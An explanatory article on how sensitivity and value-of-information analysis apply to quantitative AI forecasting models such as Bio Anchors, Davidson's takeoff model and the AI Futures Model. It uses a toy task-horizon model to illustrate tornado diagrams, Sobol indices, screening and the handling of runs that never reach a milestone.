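# Sensitivity analysis and value of information in AI forecasting models

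## What sensitivity analysis asks of an AI forecast

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to replace the coding staff of an AI company, or how fast progress will go afterwards. A forecaster builds a model from equations that link the milestone to other quantities, such as how much computing power companies will buy, how fast algorithms improve, and how long a task current systems can finish. These quantities are the model's inputs, or parameters, and the date it returns is the output. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each one a range or a probability distribution and gets back a spread of dates.

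Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. For an AI forecast, it can show how wide the spread of dates is, which inputs make it wide, and which inputs would change someone's decision if they learned the true values. Value-of-information analysis addresses the effect on decisions by estimating how much a decision-maker gains from learning an input before choosing. The inputs that most affect the forecast are not necessarily the ones that most affect decisions. For example, an input can shift a forecast by ten years without changing any decision, while another that shifts it by six months changes an important one.

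### Task horizon and effective compute

Most recent models lean on one of two measures of progress, and some use both. The task horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took 170 software and research tasks, ranging from one second of work to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then let each AI system try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes:

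p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% task horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the modeled success probability is 0.8. In this data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, notes that neither figure is the time a system can work unattended.

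The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis, uses 228 of them.

Effective compute is the computation that goes into training an AI system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP of the 2020 kind. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into a product:

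effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the terms multiply, their continuous growth rates add. Underestimating any one growth rate therefore makes the forecast date too late, and the error compounds every year.

### Six models

Bio Anchors, the oldest of the six, comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It predicts when an AI project could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra uses biological quantities to estimate how much compute such training might need, then compares these estimates with trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending. The research group Epoch AI summarizes the anchors as ranging from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation in one human brain up to age 32, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history,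 with a median date around 2050.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends Bio Anchors to predict takeoff speed, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Its inputs include the effective compute needed at each level, the growth of investment and the returns to research. In the model, partial automation speeds up further research. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, predicts how world output, investment and the share of labour tasks automated by AI will change over time. It converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, effective compute into automation, and automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested.

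Three later models forecast when AI will automate AI companies' own work. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the AI 2027 timelines model, predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates the task horizon up to the length such a system would need. The other starts from the date when AI masters a benchmark of research engineering and adds the months needed to close the remaining gaps. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, predicts when AI will be able to stand in for a project's whole coding staff (an "automated coder") and how fast AI will then progress towards superintelligence. Its 33 parameters cover the growth of the task horizon, the supply of compute and researchers, and the quality of AI systems'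 research judgement.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's horizon paper, found the AI Futures Model too complex and too dependent on the task horizon. In February 2026 he set out his own model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and predicts when AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development. It leaves out the task horizon and uses the growth of compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency, and the share of research that AI already automates.

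The word "horizon" has an older meaning in this literature. The AI Futures Project, in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, credits Cotra with the first discussion of horizons it knows of. Her "effective horizon length" is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to a system has made it better or worse, so estimates of horizons in the older and newer senses are not simply interchangeable.

### A toy model

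A model with two inputs is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the best AI system has a task horizon of 12 hours and a milestone requires a longer one. Let n be the number of doublings still needed and d the number of months each doubling takes. The months to the milestone are then

Y = n × d

Suppose n can take any value from 4 to 10 and d any value from 3 to 7, including fractions, with all values in each range equally likely and the two inputs independent. Four doublings take the horizon to 192 hours, a little over a working month, and ten take it to 12,288 hours, about six working years. All these numbers are illustrative, and the real uncertainty about the required horizon is larger. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder would need, on an extended version of METR's tasks, runs from one month to 1,200 years.

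Monte Carlo simulation turns the two ranges into a spread of dates. The computer picks random values of n and d, multiplies them, records the result and repeats. One draw might be n = 5 and d = 6, which gives 30 months, and another n = 8.5 and d = 6.4, which gives 54.4. After many thousands of draws, the distribution of results settles, with a mean of 35 months and a median of about 33. A tenth of the results lie below 20 months and a tenth above 52. The extremes of 12 and 70 months almost never appear, because they occur only when both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges or both are at the top.

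Taking more draws reduces the random error in the estimated mean, to only about 0.12 months with 10,000 draws, but it doesn't make the milestone any more predictable. For a model this small, one could work out the distribution with calculus instead of simulation, but that isn't possible for a model with 33 interacting inputs.

The toy model assumes that every doubling takes equally long. A variant lets each doubling take (1 − g) times as long as the one before, so that the total is d + d(1 − g) + d(1 − g)² and so on for n terms. The sum is

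Y = d(1 − (1 − g)ⁿ)/g

As g approaches zero, the wait becomes n × d again. With n = 7, d = 5 and g = 0.1, the wait falls from 35 months to 26. A negative g makes successive doublings slower, and at g = −0.1 the wait rises to 47 months. For any positive g below 1, the wait stays below d/g (50 months when g = 0.1) however many doublings the milestone requires, so the horizon would grow without limit in a finite time.

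The AI 2027 timelines model has a direct counterpart to this variant. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, to a trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Both gave 10 per cent to a trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent more time. The AI Futures Model has an input for the same effect, called the doubling difficulty growth factor.

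### What the width of a spread depends on

Davidson applied the procedure to a large model. He ran 10,000 simulations, using a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value for the inputs. He put half the sampling weight between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. He correlated some inputs, so that runs with fast growth in software spending tended to have fast growth in hardware spending too. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research and development.

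Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. A single run with every input at its best guess gave about five years. Part of the difference comes from the redrawing, which cut the median gap in effective compute between the two levels of automation from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The median of a Monte Carlo simulation can therefore differ from the forecast made with every input at its best guess.

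Correlation between inputs can widen the spread of a forecast even when the uncertainty about each input stays the same. Kwa drew the underlying quantities in his model independently, as the toy model does. If n and d in the toy model instead rose and fell in lockstep, with each range unchanged, the band holding the middle 80 per cent of results would widen from 20–52 months to 16–62.

A spread also covers only what the forecaster allowed to vary. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They recalculated the date 10,000 times while randomly resampling the tasks, runs and AI systems, adding noise to the human times and altering the fitting method. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval is narrow for a forecast of this kind because the exercise left out future changes in the trend and whether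 the tasks resemble real work, to which they attribute most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* also resamples the AI systems 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and its bands likewise exclude uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

Bio Anchors had a related problem. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now treat as central, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had earlier called the model overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Algorithmic progress then turned out to be much faster than Cotra had assumed. A fixed input adds nothing to the forecast's spread, so a method that divides the spread among the inputs scores it zero, even when an error in it could move the forecast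 by decades.

Epoch AI concedes in *GATE* that varying the parameters would not make up for mechanisms the model lacks, such as a shortage of training data, or for its treatment of all algorithmic progress as a single quantity. The model treats a better algorithm as an increase in effective compute, whether it reduces the compute needed for an old task or makes a new task possible.

### From width to causes and decisions

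The spread of results doesn't show which inputs produced it. In the toy draws above, few doublings at a slow pace and many doublings at a fast pace gave almost the same date. To find the causes, an analyst has to record the sampled inputs with each result and look for patterns, or rerun the model with some inputs fixed. Davidson did the latter in a "parameter-importance analysis" separate from his simulations, and ranked the compute needed to train human-level AI first. Such a ranking depends on the model and the input ranges, so it applies to the real world only to the extent that both are right.

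Whether an input matters to a decision depends on what the decision-maker can do and by when, which are facts from outside the model. In the toy model the milestone never arrives before month 12, so a regulator who starts today and needs ten months to bring a rule into force will be ready in every run, and learning more about n or d can't change that. With the same spread of dates, a regulator who needs three years would be too late in about 58 per cent of the runs. For that regulator, better knowledge of either input could settle whether to draft the full rule or rush out a stopgap.

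## Changing one input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is the most direct way to find out which inputs produce a forecast's spread. The modeler changes each input in turn, holds the others fixed and records how far the forecast date shifts.

### Drawing a tornado diagram

The analyst goes through five steps:

1. Choose a baseline value for every input, usually its median or mean, and run the model once.
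2. Choose a low and a high value for every input, commonly the 10th and 90th percentiles of its distribution.
3. Run the model with one input at its low value and the rest at baseline, then with that input at its high value. Repeat for each input.
4. For each input, take the difference between the two results. This is its swing.
5. Draw each pair of results as a horizontal bar around the baseline result, with the widest bar at the top.

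The tornado diagram gets its name from its bars, which get shorter towards the bottom. In health economics, the bars usually show how a treatment's cost-effectiveness varies, according to YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016). In an AI forecast, they would show how the predicted date varies.

In the toy model, a baseline of n = 7 doublings at d = 5 months each gives a wait of 35 months. Using the ends of the two ranges as the low and high values gives these results:

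| Input | Range | Months at low value | Months at high value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, doublings needed | 4 to 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| d, months per doubling | 3 to 7 | 21 | 49 | 28 |

So n narrowly has the top bar in the tornado diagram. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead shrinks the swings to 24 and 22.4 months, but n still ranks first.

*Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024) divides each swing by the distance between the input's low and high values. This gives a slope, but slopes for inputs with different units can't be compared. A tornado diagram shows the undivided swings, which can be compared here because they are all in months.

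The tornado diagram belongs to decision analysis, a field that Ronald Howard named in the 1960s and that helps people choose between options under uncertainty. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* (Eschenbach, 1992) explains that engineering economists more commonly used a different chart, the spiderplot. It has one line per input, showing how the result changes as that input moves away from its baseline, often in percentage terms. In the toy model the two lines overlap, because increasing either input by 10 per cent adds 10 per cent to the wait. The line for n extends 43 per cent on either side of the baseline, and the line for d extends 40 per cent. The tornado diagram gives n a longer bar but doesn't show that its wider range is the only reason. Eschenbach recommends that analysts often use both charts, because a tornado diagram can summarise many inputs, while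 a spiderplot shows more detail about a few, including how far each would have to move to reach a break-even point.

### A third input can reverse the ranking

The results above take g as zero. This is the toy model's third input, which makes successive doublings faster if it is positive and slower if it is negative. Repeating the analysis at three values of g, with the same baseline and ranges for n and d, gives:

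| g | Months at baseline | Swing from n | Swing from d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 47.4 | 56.5 | 37.9 |
| 0 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 26.1 | 15.4 | 20.9 |

At g = 0.1 the order reverses and d ranks first, although nothing about n or d has changed. When doublings speed up, the later ones are short. If the first takes 5 months, the tenth takes only 1.9, so needing ten doublings rather than seven adds little to the wait. Changing d still has its full effect because it scales every doubling. When doublings slow down, the later ones are the longest, so n matters much more.

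A small change in g reverses the order of the two swings. They are equal when g is just under 0.02, meaning each doubling takes about 2 per cent less time than the last. No one can currently measure the trend in AI progress that precisely.

Including g in the tornado diagram doesn't fix this. Moving g from −0.1 to 0.1 while n and d stay at baseline shortens the wait from 47.4 to 26.1 months. This 21-month swing is the smallest of the three, so an analyst who used the diagram to decide which inputs to stop studying would drop g, even though g determines how the other two rank.

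The bars also don't add up to the effect of moving several inputs together. With g = 0, raising n to 10 adds 15 months and raising d to 7 adds 14. Adding both effects to the baseline gives a wait of 64 months, but the model gives 70 when both inputs are high. If g is also at −0.1, adding all three effects to the baseline gives 76 months, but the model gives 112. The differences come from interactions, which a one-at-a-time analysis can't detect because it never moves two inputs together.

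Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed published work in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and found that some researchers nonetheless treat the lowest and highest results from such an analysis as the full range of uncertainty. For the toy model with g = 0, that would mean reporting a range of 20 to 50 months when the model can return anything from 12 to 70.

### The geometric objection

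*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a general geometric argument against the method, based on the input combinations it tests. If every input is rescaled so that its range has length one, the possible combinations form a square with two inputs, a cube with three, and a hypercube with more. The baseline is at the centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre, and never to a corner, where several inputs take extreme values at once.

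All the points in the analysis therefore lie inside or on the sphere that just touches the faces of the cube. The share of the space that this sphere fills falls quickly as the number of inputs, k, grows:

share = π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79 per cent for two inputs, 52 per cent for three and about 0.25 per cent for ten. It is 1.6 per cent for the eight parameters of Kwa's model and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the 33 of the AI Futures Model. Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, since it tests only points on a cross of lines through the centre of the sphere.

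Saltelli (2016) described the result with ten inputs as "a state of total blindness about what the model really does", which is too strong as a general claim because the geometry measures how many combinations the analysis leaves out, not how wrong its ranking is. If a model is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the analyst can calculate the result at any corner exactly from the bars, and running the model there would add no information. Some corners are also combinations that nobody believes, like the ones that Davidson redrew in his simulations.

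The geometry does show that the method can't be used to check its main assumption. A linear model and one with large interactions can produce the same tornado chart, and only runs that change more than one input at once can distinguish them. The simplest such run sets every input to the value that delays the milestone. In the three-input toy model, this run gives 112 months instead of the expected 76, which shows that the bars miss interactions between inputs. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because interactions can cancel out.

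### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues took the 20 most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis from each of 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. After removing duplicates and papers with no relevant analysis, they had 280. Of these, 34 per cent used one-at-a-time methods and 41 per cent used global methods, which move inputs together across their ranges. In the remaining 25 per cent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. About 61 per cent of the papers used clearly nonlinear models, and only 7 or 8 per cent used clearly linear ones.

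These figures probably understate how common the practice is, because highly cited papers should be better than average. A cruder search for the names of global methods in a much larger set of papers found an even smaller share using them. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, conclude that local methods, which study a model around a single point, still dominate in practically every discipline. They note that in operations research, changing two factors together can alter the best plan even when changing either alone does not.

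In medicine and economics, Saltelli and colleagues often found a Monte Carlo simulation of the whole model alongside a tornado chart that varies one input at a time. They find this odd, because the simulation already contains better evidence about which inputs matter. Plotting its results against each sampled input reveals that evidence without running the model again. The same is true of any AI forecast that comes with thousands of simulations.

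### What the method is good for

One-at-a-time analysis needs few model runs. Testing a low and a high value for each of 33 inputs takes 67 runs, including the baseline, whereas testing every combination of those values would take 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The results are also easy to interpret without statistics, because when only one input has changed, any change in the result must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and suggest that some researchers may not know that global methods exist or may lack the training to use them.

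The method also helps find mistakes. Venton and Wright recommend sensitivity analysis as an early "sanity check". If an expert expects the output to rise with an input and it doesn't change, the model probably contains an error. If the toy model returned the same wait for d = 3 and d = 7, the programmer would know which line of code to inspect. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE similarly suggests that users who get a surprising result change the parameters slightly, because a large jump in the output may mean that the numerical solver has failed. Global analysis often exposes more bugs, since unusual combinations of inputs are more likely to make a model crash, but a one-at-a-time run makes the cause easier to find.

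The ranking is also reliable when interactions are small. If the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's swing is the same whatever the values of the other inputs. This holds even if the effects are nonlinear, but an input that raises the output and then lowers it again can have a large effect in the middle of its range and almost no swing between the ends.

A model that multiplies its inputs can often meet this condition after a change of scale. In the basic toy model, moving n from 4 to 10 makes the wait 2.5 times as long whatever the value of d, and moving d from 3 to 7 makes it 2.33 times as long whatever the value of n. Reporting ratios instead of months therefore removes the interaction. This also works for effective compute, which is a product too. It doesn't work once g enters the toy model. At g = 0.1, moving n makes the wait only 1.89 times as long,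 and d ranks first again. Reporting ratios is also unlikely to work for models in which automation speeds up the research that leads to more automation, because the strength of that feedback depends on several inputs at once.

### Letting the other inputs vary

A similar-looking chart doesn't depend on a single baseline. The analyst fixes one input at a value, draws all the others at random from their distributions, and records the mean or median result. Repeating this at several values produces a curve for that input. Kwa's timelines model includes a chart of this kind that plots the median forecast year against each parameter.

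Suppose that in the toy model g is equally likely to be −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and n and d vary over their usual ranges. Moving n from 4 to 10 then raises the mean wait by 34 months, from 20.1 to 54.1, and moving d from 3 to 7 raises it by 29 months, from 21.9 to 51.1. The ranking of n above d depends on how likely each of the three values of g is, but not on which one the analyst picks as a baseline, as it would in the tornado at g = 0 or g = 0.1.

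The average can still hide a reversal. Overall, n matters more than d, but d matters more whenever doublings speed up by 10 per cent, which the analyst can find out only by fixing two inputs at once. The same limit applies when Kwa argues from his curves that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research, the two inputs with the largest effects in his chart. A chart with two inputs fixed would test that claim more directly than separate curves do. In its note, METR calls the exercise a "basic" sensitivity analysis.

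### The analyses that come with AI models

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and put it on a website with two ways to explore its sensitivity. One is a "playground" where visitors enter their own parameter values and see the results. The other is a set of four reports: two Monte Carlo analyses, a comparison of scenarios and a ranking of parameter importance. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the importance ranking as the result of a "superficial sensitivity analysis" and directs readers mainly to the Monte Carlo analysis. That priority is fair, but readers still need the ranking to learn which inputs produce the spread in the results.

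The AI Futures Model also has an interactive website, where the main sliders control five of the model's 33 parameters. The developers chose these five because they had the largest effects on both timelines and takeoff in a basic sensitivity analysis. The other parameters are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that turn off parts of the model. A visitor who moves one slider and watches the date change is doing a one-at-a-time analysis by hand, starting from the site's default values.

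Those defaults matter because many of them are judgement calls. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, says that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", and it invites readers who disagree to substitute their own. A reader could, for example, make the task horizon grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially. This is the same kind of change as moving g from 0.1 to 0 in the toy model, which reversed the order of the other two inputs. The five main sliders may then no longer be the five that matter most, and the reader would have to rerun the analysis from the new baseline to find out.

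## Variance-based analysis with Sobol indices

In a variance-based analysis, the analyst varies every input at once, without a baseline, and calculates how much of the spread in the results each input accounts for. The spread is measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. In the toy model with g = 0, the wait has a mean of 35 months, a variance of 144.3, and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 12 months.

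### Dividing up the variance

Suppose the analyst learned the true value of one input, Xᵢ. The other inputs would still be uncertain, so the output would keep some of its variance, and how much would depend on the value of Xᵢ. The average of this remaining variance, over all the values Xᵢ could take, is E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)], where E stands for an average and the upright bar for "given". A general rule of probability connects it to the original variance:

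Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]

The first term on the right is therefore the average reduction in variance from learning Xᵢ. As a share of the total, it is the first-order Sobol index:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

If the inputs are independent, the whole variance splits into one term for each input, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, which describes software for these calculations, credit the split to the mathematician Ilya Sobol' in 1993. The terms add up to the total variance, but a model with ten inputs already has 1,023 of them. In 1996, Homma and Saltelli proposed the total-order index, which collects every term that involves a given input:

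Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ means every input except Xᵢ, so the numerator is the average variance that would remain if the analyst knew everything else.

The toy model is simple enough to split by hand. With n averaging 7 and d averaging 5, its product can be written as

n × d = 35 + 5(n − 7) + 7(d − 5) + (n − 7)(d − 5)

The variance of an evenly spread input is its range squared, divided by 12. That gives 6²/12 = 3 for n and 4²/12 = 1.33 for d. Because the inputs are independent, the variances of the three uncertain terms simply add:

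| Source of variance | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| n alone | 5² × 3 | 75 | 0.52 |
| d alone | 7² × 1.33 | 65.3 | 0.45 |
| n and d together | 3 × 1.33 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 144.3 | 1 |

The first-order indices are 0.52 for n and 0.45 for d. Adding the interaction to each gives total-order indices of 0.55 and 0.48, which sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

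An index of 0.52 means that learning n would, on average, roughly halve the variance of the date, which would lower the standard deviation only from 12 months to about 8.3. The actual reduction depends on the value of n. The standard deviation would fall to 4.6 months if n turned out to be 4, but only to 11.5 months if n turned out to be 10.

### What interactions do to the ranking

With g back in the model, and equally likely to be −0.1, 0 or 0.1, the variance of the wait doubles to 292 and the indices become:

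| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| n, doublings needed | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| g, change per doubling | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| d, months per doubling | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The first-order indices now sum to 0.88. Interactions account for the remaining 12 per cent of the variance, and two-thirds of that comes from the interaction between n and g. g ranks high largely because its distribution puts two-thirds of the probability on the two extreme values. If it were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, g would rank below d.

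Learning an input's value can also make a forecast less certain. If g were −0.1, the variance of the wait would rise from 292 to 405, because uncertainty about how many doublings are needed affects the wait more when each doubling is slower. The index for g is still positive because the other two possible values reduce the variance by more than this one raises it. The overall indices also don't show that the ranking of d and n reverses at g = 0.1, where d would have a first-order index of 0.63 and n would have 0.35.

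An input's first-order and total-order indices can differ widely. *Application of a variance-based sensitivity analysis method to the Biomass Scenario Learning* (Jadun, Vimmerstedt and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a biofuel model with three competing technologies, A, B and C, each of which gets cheaper as industry gains experience with it. The nine inputs set how quickly costs fall for each technology at the pilot, demonstration and commercial stages, and the output is total biofuel production in 2030. The commercial learning rate of technology C has a first-order index of 0.013, with a 95% interval that includes zero, but a total-order index of 0.14. It ranks sixth by first-order index and fourth by total-order index.

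C's learning rate matters mainly in combination with B's because the technologies compete. Technology A tends to take over the market, but is less likely to do so if B and C both have high learning rates. A one-at-a-time analysis could therefore miss C's effect, depending on B's learning rate at the chosen baseline. First-order indices account for only 67 per cent of the variance in this model.

The first-order index helps the analyst choose which input to study next, since it gives the expected reduction in variance from learning that input alone. Deciding which inputs to stop varying requires the total-order index, because only a total-order index near zero means that an input has almost no effect on the variance, alone or in combination with other inputs. In the biofuel model, both indices are zero for the demonstration-stage learning rate of C, as expected, because the model has no demonstration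 plants for C.

### Estimating the indices from model runs

For a larger model, the analyst has to estimate the indices from repeated runs. The usual design starts with two tables of random input values, A and B, each with N rows, one per run, and k columns, one per input. The analyst then makes k more tables, each a copy of A with a different column replaced by the same column from B. Running the model on every row of all k + 2 tables takes N(k + 2) runs.

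The two draws from the toy model's Monte Carlo simulation can serve as one row of each table. Row A has n = 5 and d = 6, for a wait of 30 months, and row B has n = 8.5 and d = 6.4, for a wait of 54.4 months. Replacing only n in row A with the value from row B gives 8.5 × 6 = 51 months. Replacing only d gives 5 × 6.4 = 32 months.

Comparing two rows that differ only in n shows how much n matters when the other inputs are fixed. Averaging half the squared difference in their outputs over all such pairs estimates the numerator of n's total-order index. This row gives (30 − 51)²/2 = 220.5 for n and (30 − 32)²/2 = 2 for d. These are far from the true values of 79 and 69.3, so the method needs many rows.

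For the first-order index, the analyst multiplies the result from B by the change that the replacement caused, which is 54.4 × (51 − 30) for n, and averages over rows. The modified row shares only n with row B, so the two results tend to rise and fall together only to the extent that n alone drives them. The average tends towards 75. Saltelli and colleagues recommended this pair of formulas in 2010. Jadun and colleagues compared the pair with two older sets and found that it gave similar indices but narrower confidence intervals for the total-order ones. Jadun and colleagues also subtracted an approximate mean from the outputs first, which reduces numerical error when the outputs are large.

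With N = 1,024, Kwa's eight-input model needs 10,240 runs, and the 33-input AI Futures Model needs 35,840. At one second per run, the larger analysis takes about ten hours on a single processor. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that two starting tables work better than designs with more. Puy and colleagues by default fill the tables with quasi-random numbers instead of purely random ones, because they cover the input space more evenly.

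The right N depends on the model. Venton and Wright recommend recalculating the indices with larger and larger samples until they settle, which took about 700 rows for a heart model with 14 inputs. An estimate below 0 or above 1 is a sign that the sample is too small. Some analysts round such values to 0 or 1, but Venton and Wright advise against this because you can't predict an index's final value from an estimate that hasn't settled.

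### Cheaper first passes

If a model is slow, the analyst can first look for inputs to drop. Max Morris's screening method, published in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time analysis from many starting points. Each pass starts from a random combination of input values and changes the inputs one after another, keeping each change, so a pass through a model with k inputs takes k + 1 runs. With 33 inputs, twenty passes take 680 runs, or about 11 minutes if each run takes a second.

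The analyst records two numbers for each input: the average size of its effect, ignoring signs so that increases and decreases don't cancel, and how much the effect varies between passes. In the basic toy model, raising n by half its range adds between 9 and 21 months, depending on d, and averages 15. Raising d by half its range adds between 8 and 20 months, depending on n, and averages 14. The variation shows that the model isn't linear, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an interaction between inputs or a curved response to a single input. An input with a small average effect can usually stay fixed in the full analysis. Screening doesn't measure what share of the variance the remaining inputs account for.

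An analyst can estimate first-order indices from saved Monte Carlo runs alone. The analyst sorts the runs by one input, divides them into bins, takes the mean result in each bin, and divides the variance of these means by the total variance. Dividing the toy model's n into six equal bins gives means of 22.5, 27.5 and so on up to 47.5 months. Their variance is 72.9, so the estimated index is 0.51 instead of 0.52. Narrower bins reduce this error but hold fewer runs each, so random noise in the means makes unimportant inputs look influential. With 10,000 runs, the number Davidson used, and 50 bins, an input with no effect would have an estimated index of about 0.005, which is negligible.

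Total-order indices are harder to recover this way, because a random sample contains almost no pairs of runs that differ in only one input. The analyst can instead fit a fast approximation, often called a metamodel, to the saved runs and use it to compute the indices. Venton and Wright point out that the results then describe the approximation, so their accuracy is limited by how well it fits.

### Correlated inputs

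The variance splits cleanly only when the inputs are independent. In the extreme case where n and d always rise and fall together, so that each determines the other, learning either one gives the exact wait. Both first-order indices are therefore 1, while both total-order indices are 0 because once one input is known, the other adds no information. Someone who read the total-order indices in the usual way would conclude that neither input matters.

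Shapley effects, which Art Owen proposed for this purpose in 2014, divide the variance into shares that always sum to 1. If we learn the inputs one at a time, each input gets credit for the variance that learning it removes. Its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. In the lockstep case, whichever input comes first gets all the credit, so each has an effect of 0.5. When n and d are independent, each gets half of their small interaction, and their effects are 0.53 and 0.47.

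Exact Shapley effects require a calculation for every subset of inputs (8.6 billion for a model with 33 inputs), so analysts sample a limited number of orderings of the inputs instead. Shapley effects can also mislead, because an input that appears nowhere in the equations gets a positive score if it is correlated with one that does. The first-order index is the better guide for choosing what to study, even with correlated inputs, because it still gives the expected reduction in variance from learning one input, including whatever that input reveals about the others.

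### Runs that never reach the milestone

A forecast date may not have a variance for Sobol indices to divide, because in some runs of a timeline model the milestone never arrives, or arrives only after the simulation has stopped. Epoch AI lists Bio Anchors as giving a 78 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, and its 90th percentile only as later than 2100, so more than a fifth of the probability has no date attached.

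Recording these runs at the cut-off year makes the variance finite, but the indices then depend heavily on the cut-off chosen. Suppose progress in the basic toy model has a one in ten chance of stopping for good before the milestone, whatever the values of n and d. If the analyst records those runs as 120 months, the first-order index is 0.83 for whether progress stops and 0.08 for n. If only the cut-off changes, to 900 months, the indices become 0.998 and 0.001. Taking logarithms of the wait reduces this effect, but the index for stopping still rises from 0.57 to 0.90 between the two cut-offs.

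Another option is to discard the runs that never reach the milestone, as Davidson did when he reported takeoff lengths only for runs that reached full automation by 2100. The analysis then leaves out whether the milestone is reached at all, which may matter most. Discarding runs also makes the inputs in the remaining runs dependent on each other. If runs reach the milestone in time only with modest requirements or fast growth, then high requirements will tend to occur with fast growth among the remaining runs.

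Discarding runs doesn't guarantee a finite variance. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model in which AI research improves AI through a series of random advances, which come more quickly as capability grows. If a certain growth exponent is above zero, capability is sure to become infinite in finite time, and if the exponent is zero or below, it never does. When the exponent is positive but tiny, halving it roughly doubles the wait. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the exponent extends smoothly down to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The mean and variance of the wait are then infinite, even among the runs in which capability does become infinite. The variance computed from any finite sample will still be finite, but it won't settle as the sample grows.

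Taking logarithms solves this problem, because the log of such a wait has a finite variance. It also removes the interaction from the basic toy model, as reporting ratios did. But the log of an infinite wait is still infinite, so this remedy works only after the analyst has dealt with the runs in which the wait never ends.

The simplest way to include every run is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives by a given year. The output is 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which the answer is yes. This variance always exists and doesn't depend on what happens after the deadline. The price is a large increase in interactions, as the basic toy model shows:

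| Output | Index for n | Index for d | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to milestone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Log of months | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Arrival by month 36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Arrival by month 20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Arrival within 20 months is rare and usually requires both few doublings and a fast pace, so learning only one input is often not enough to tell whether it will happen. The deadline should come from a decision, such as the date by which a rule must be in force, because indices for one deadline can be misleading about another.

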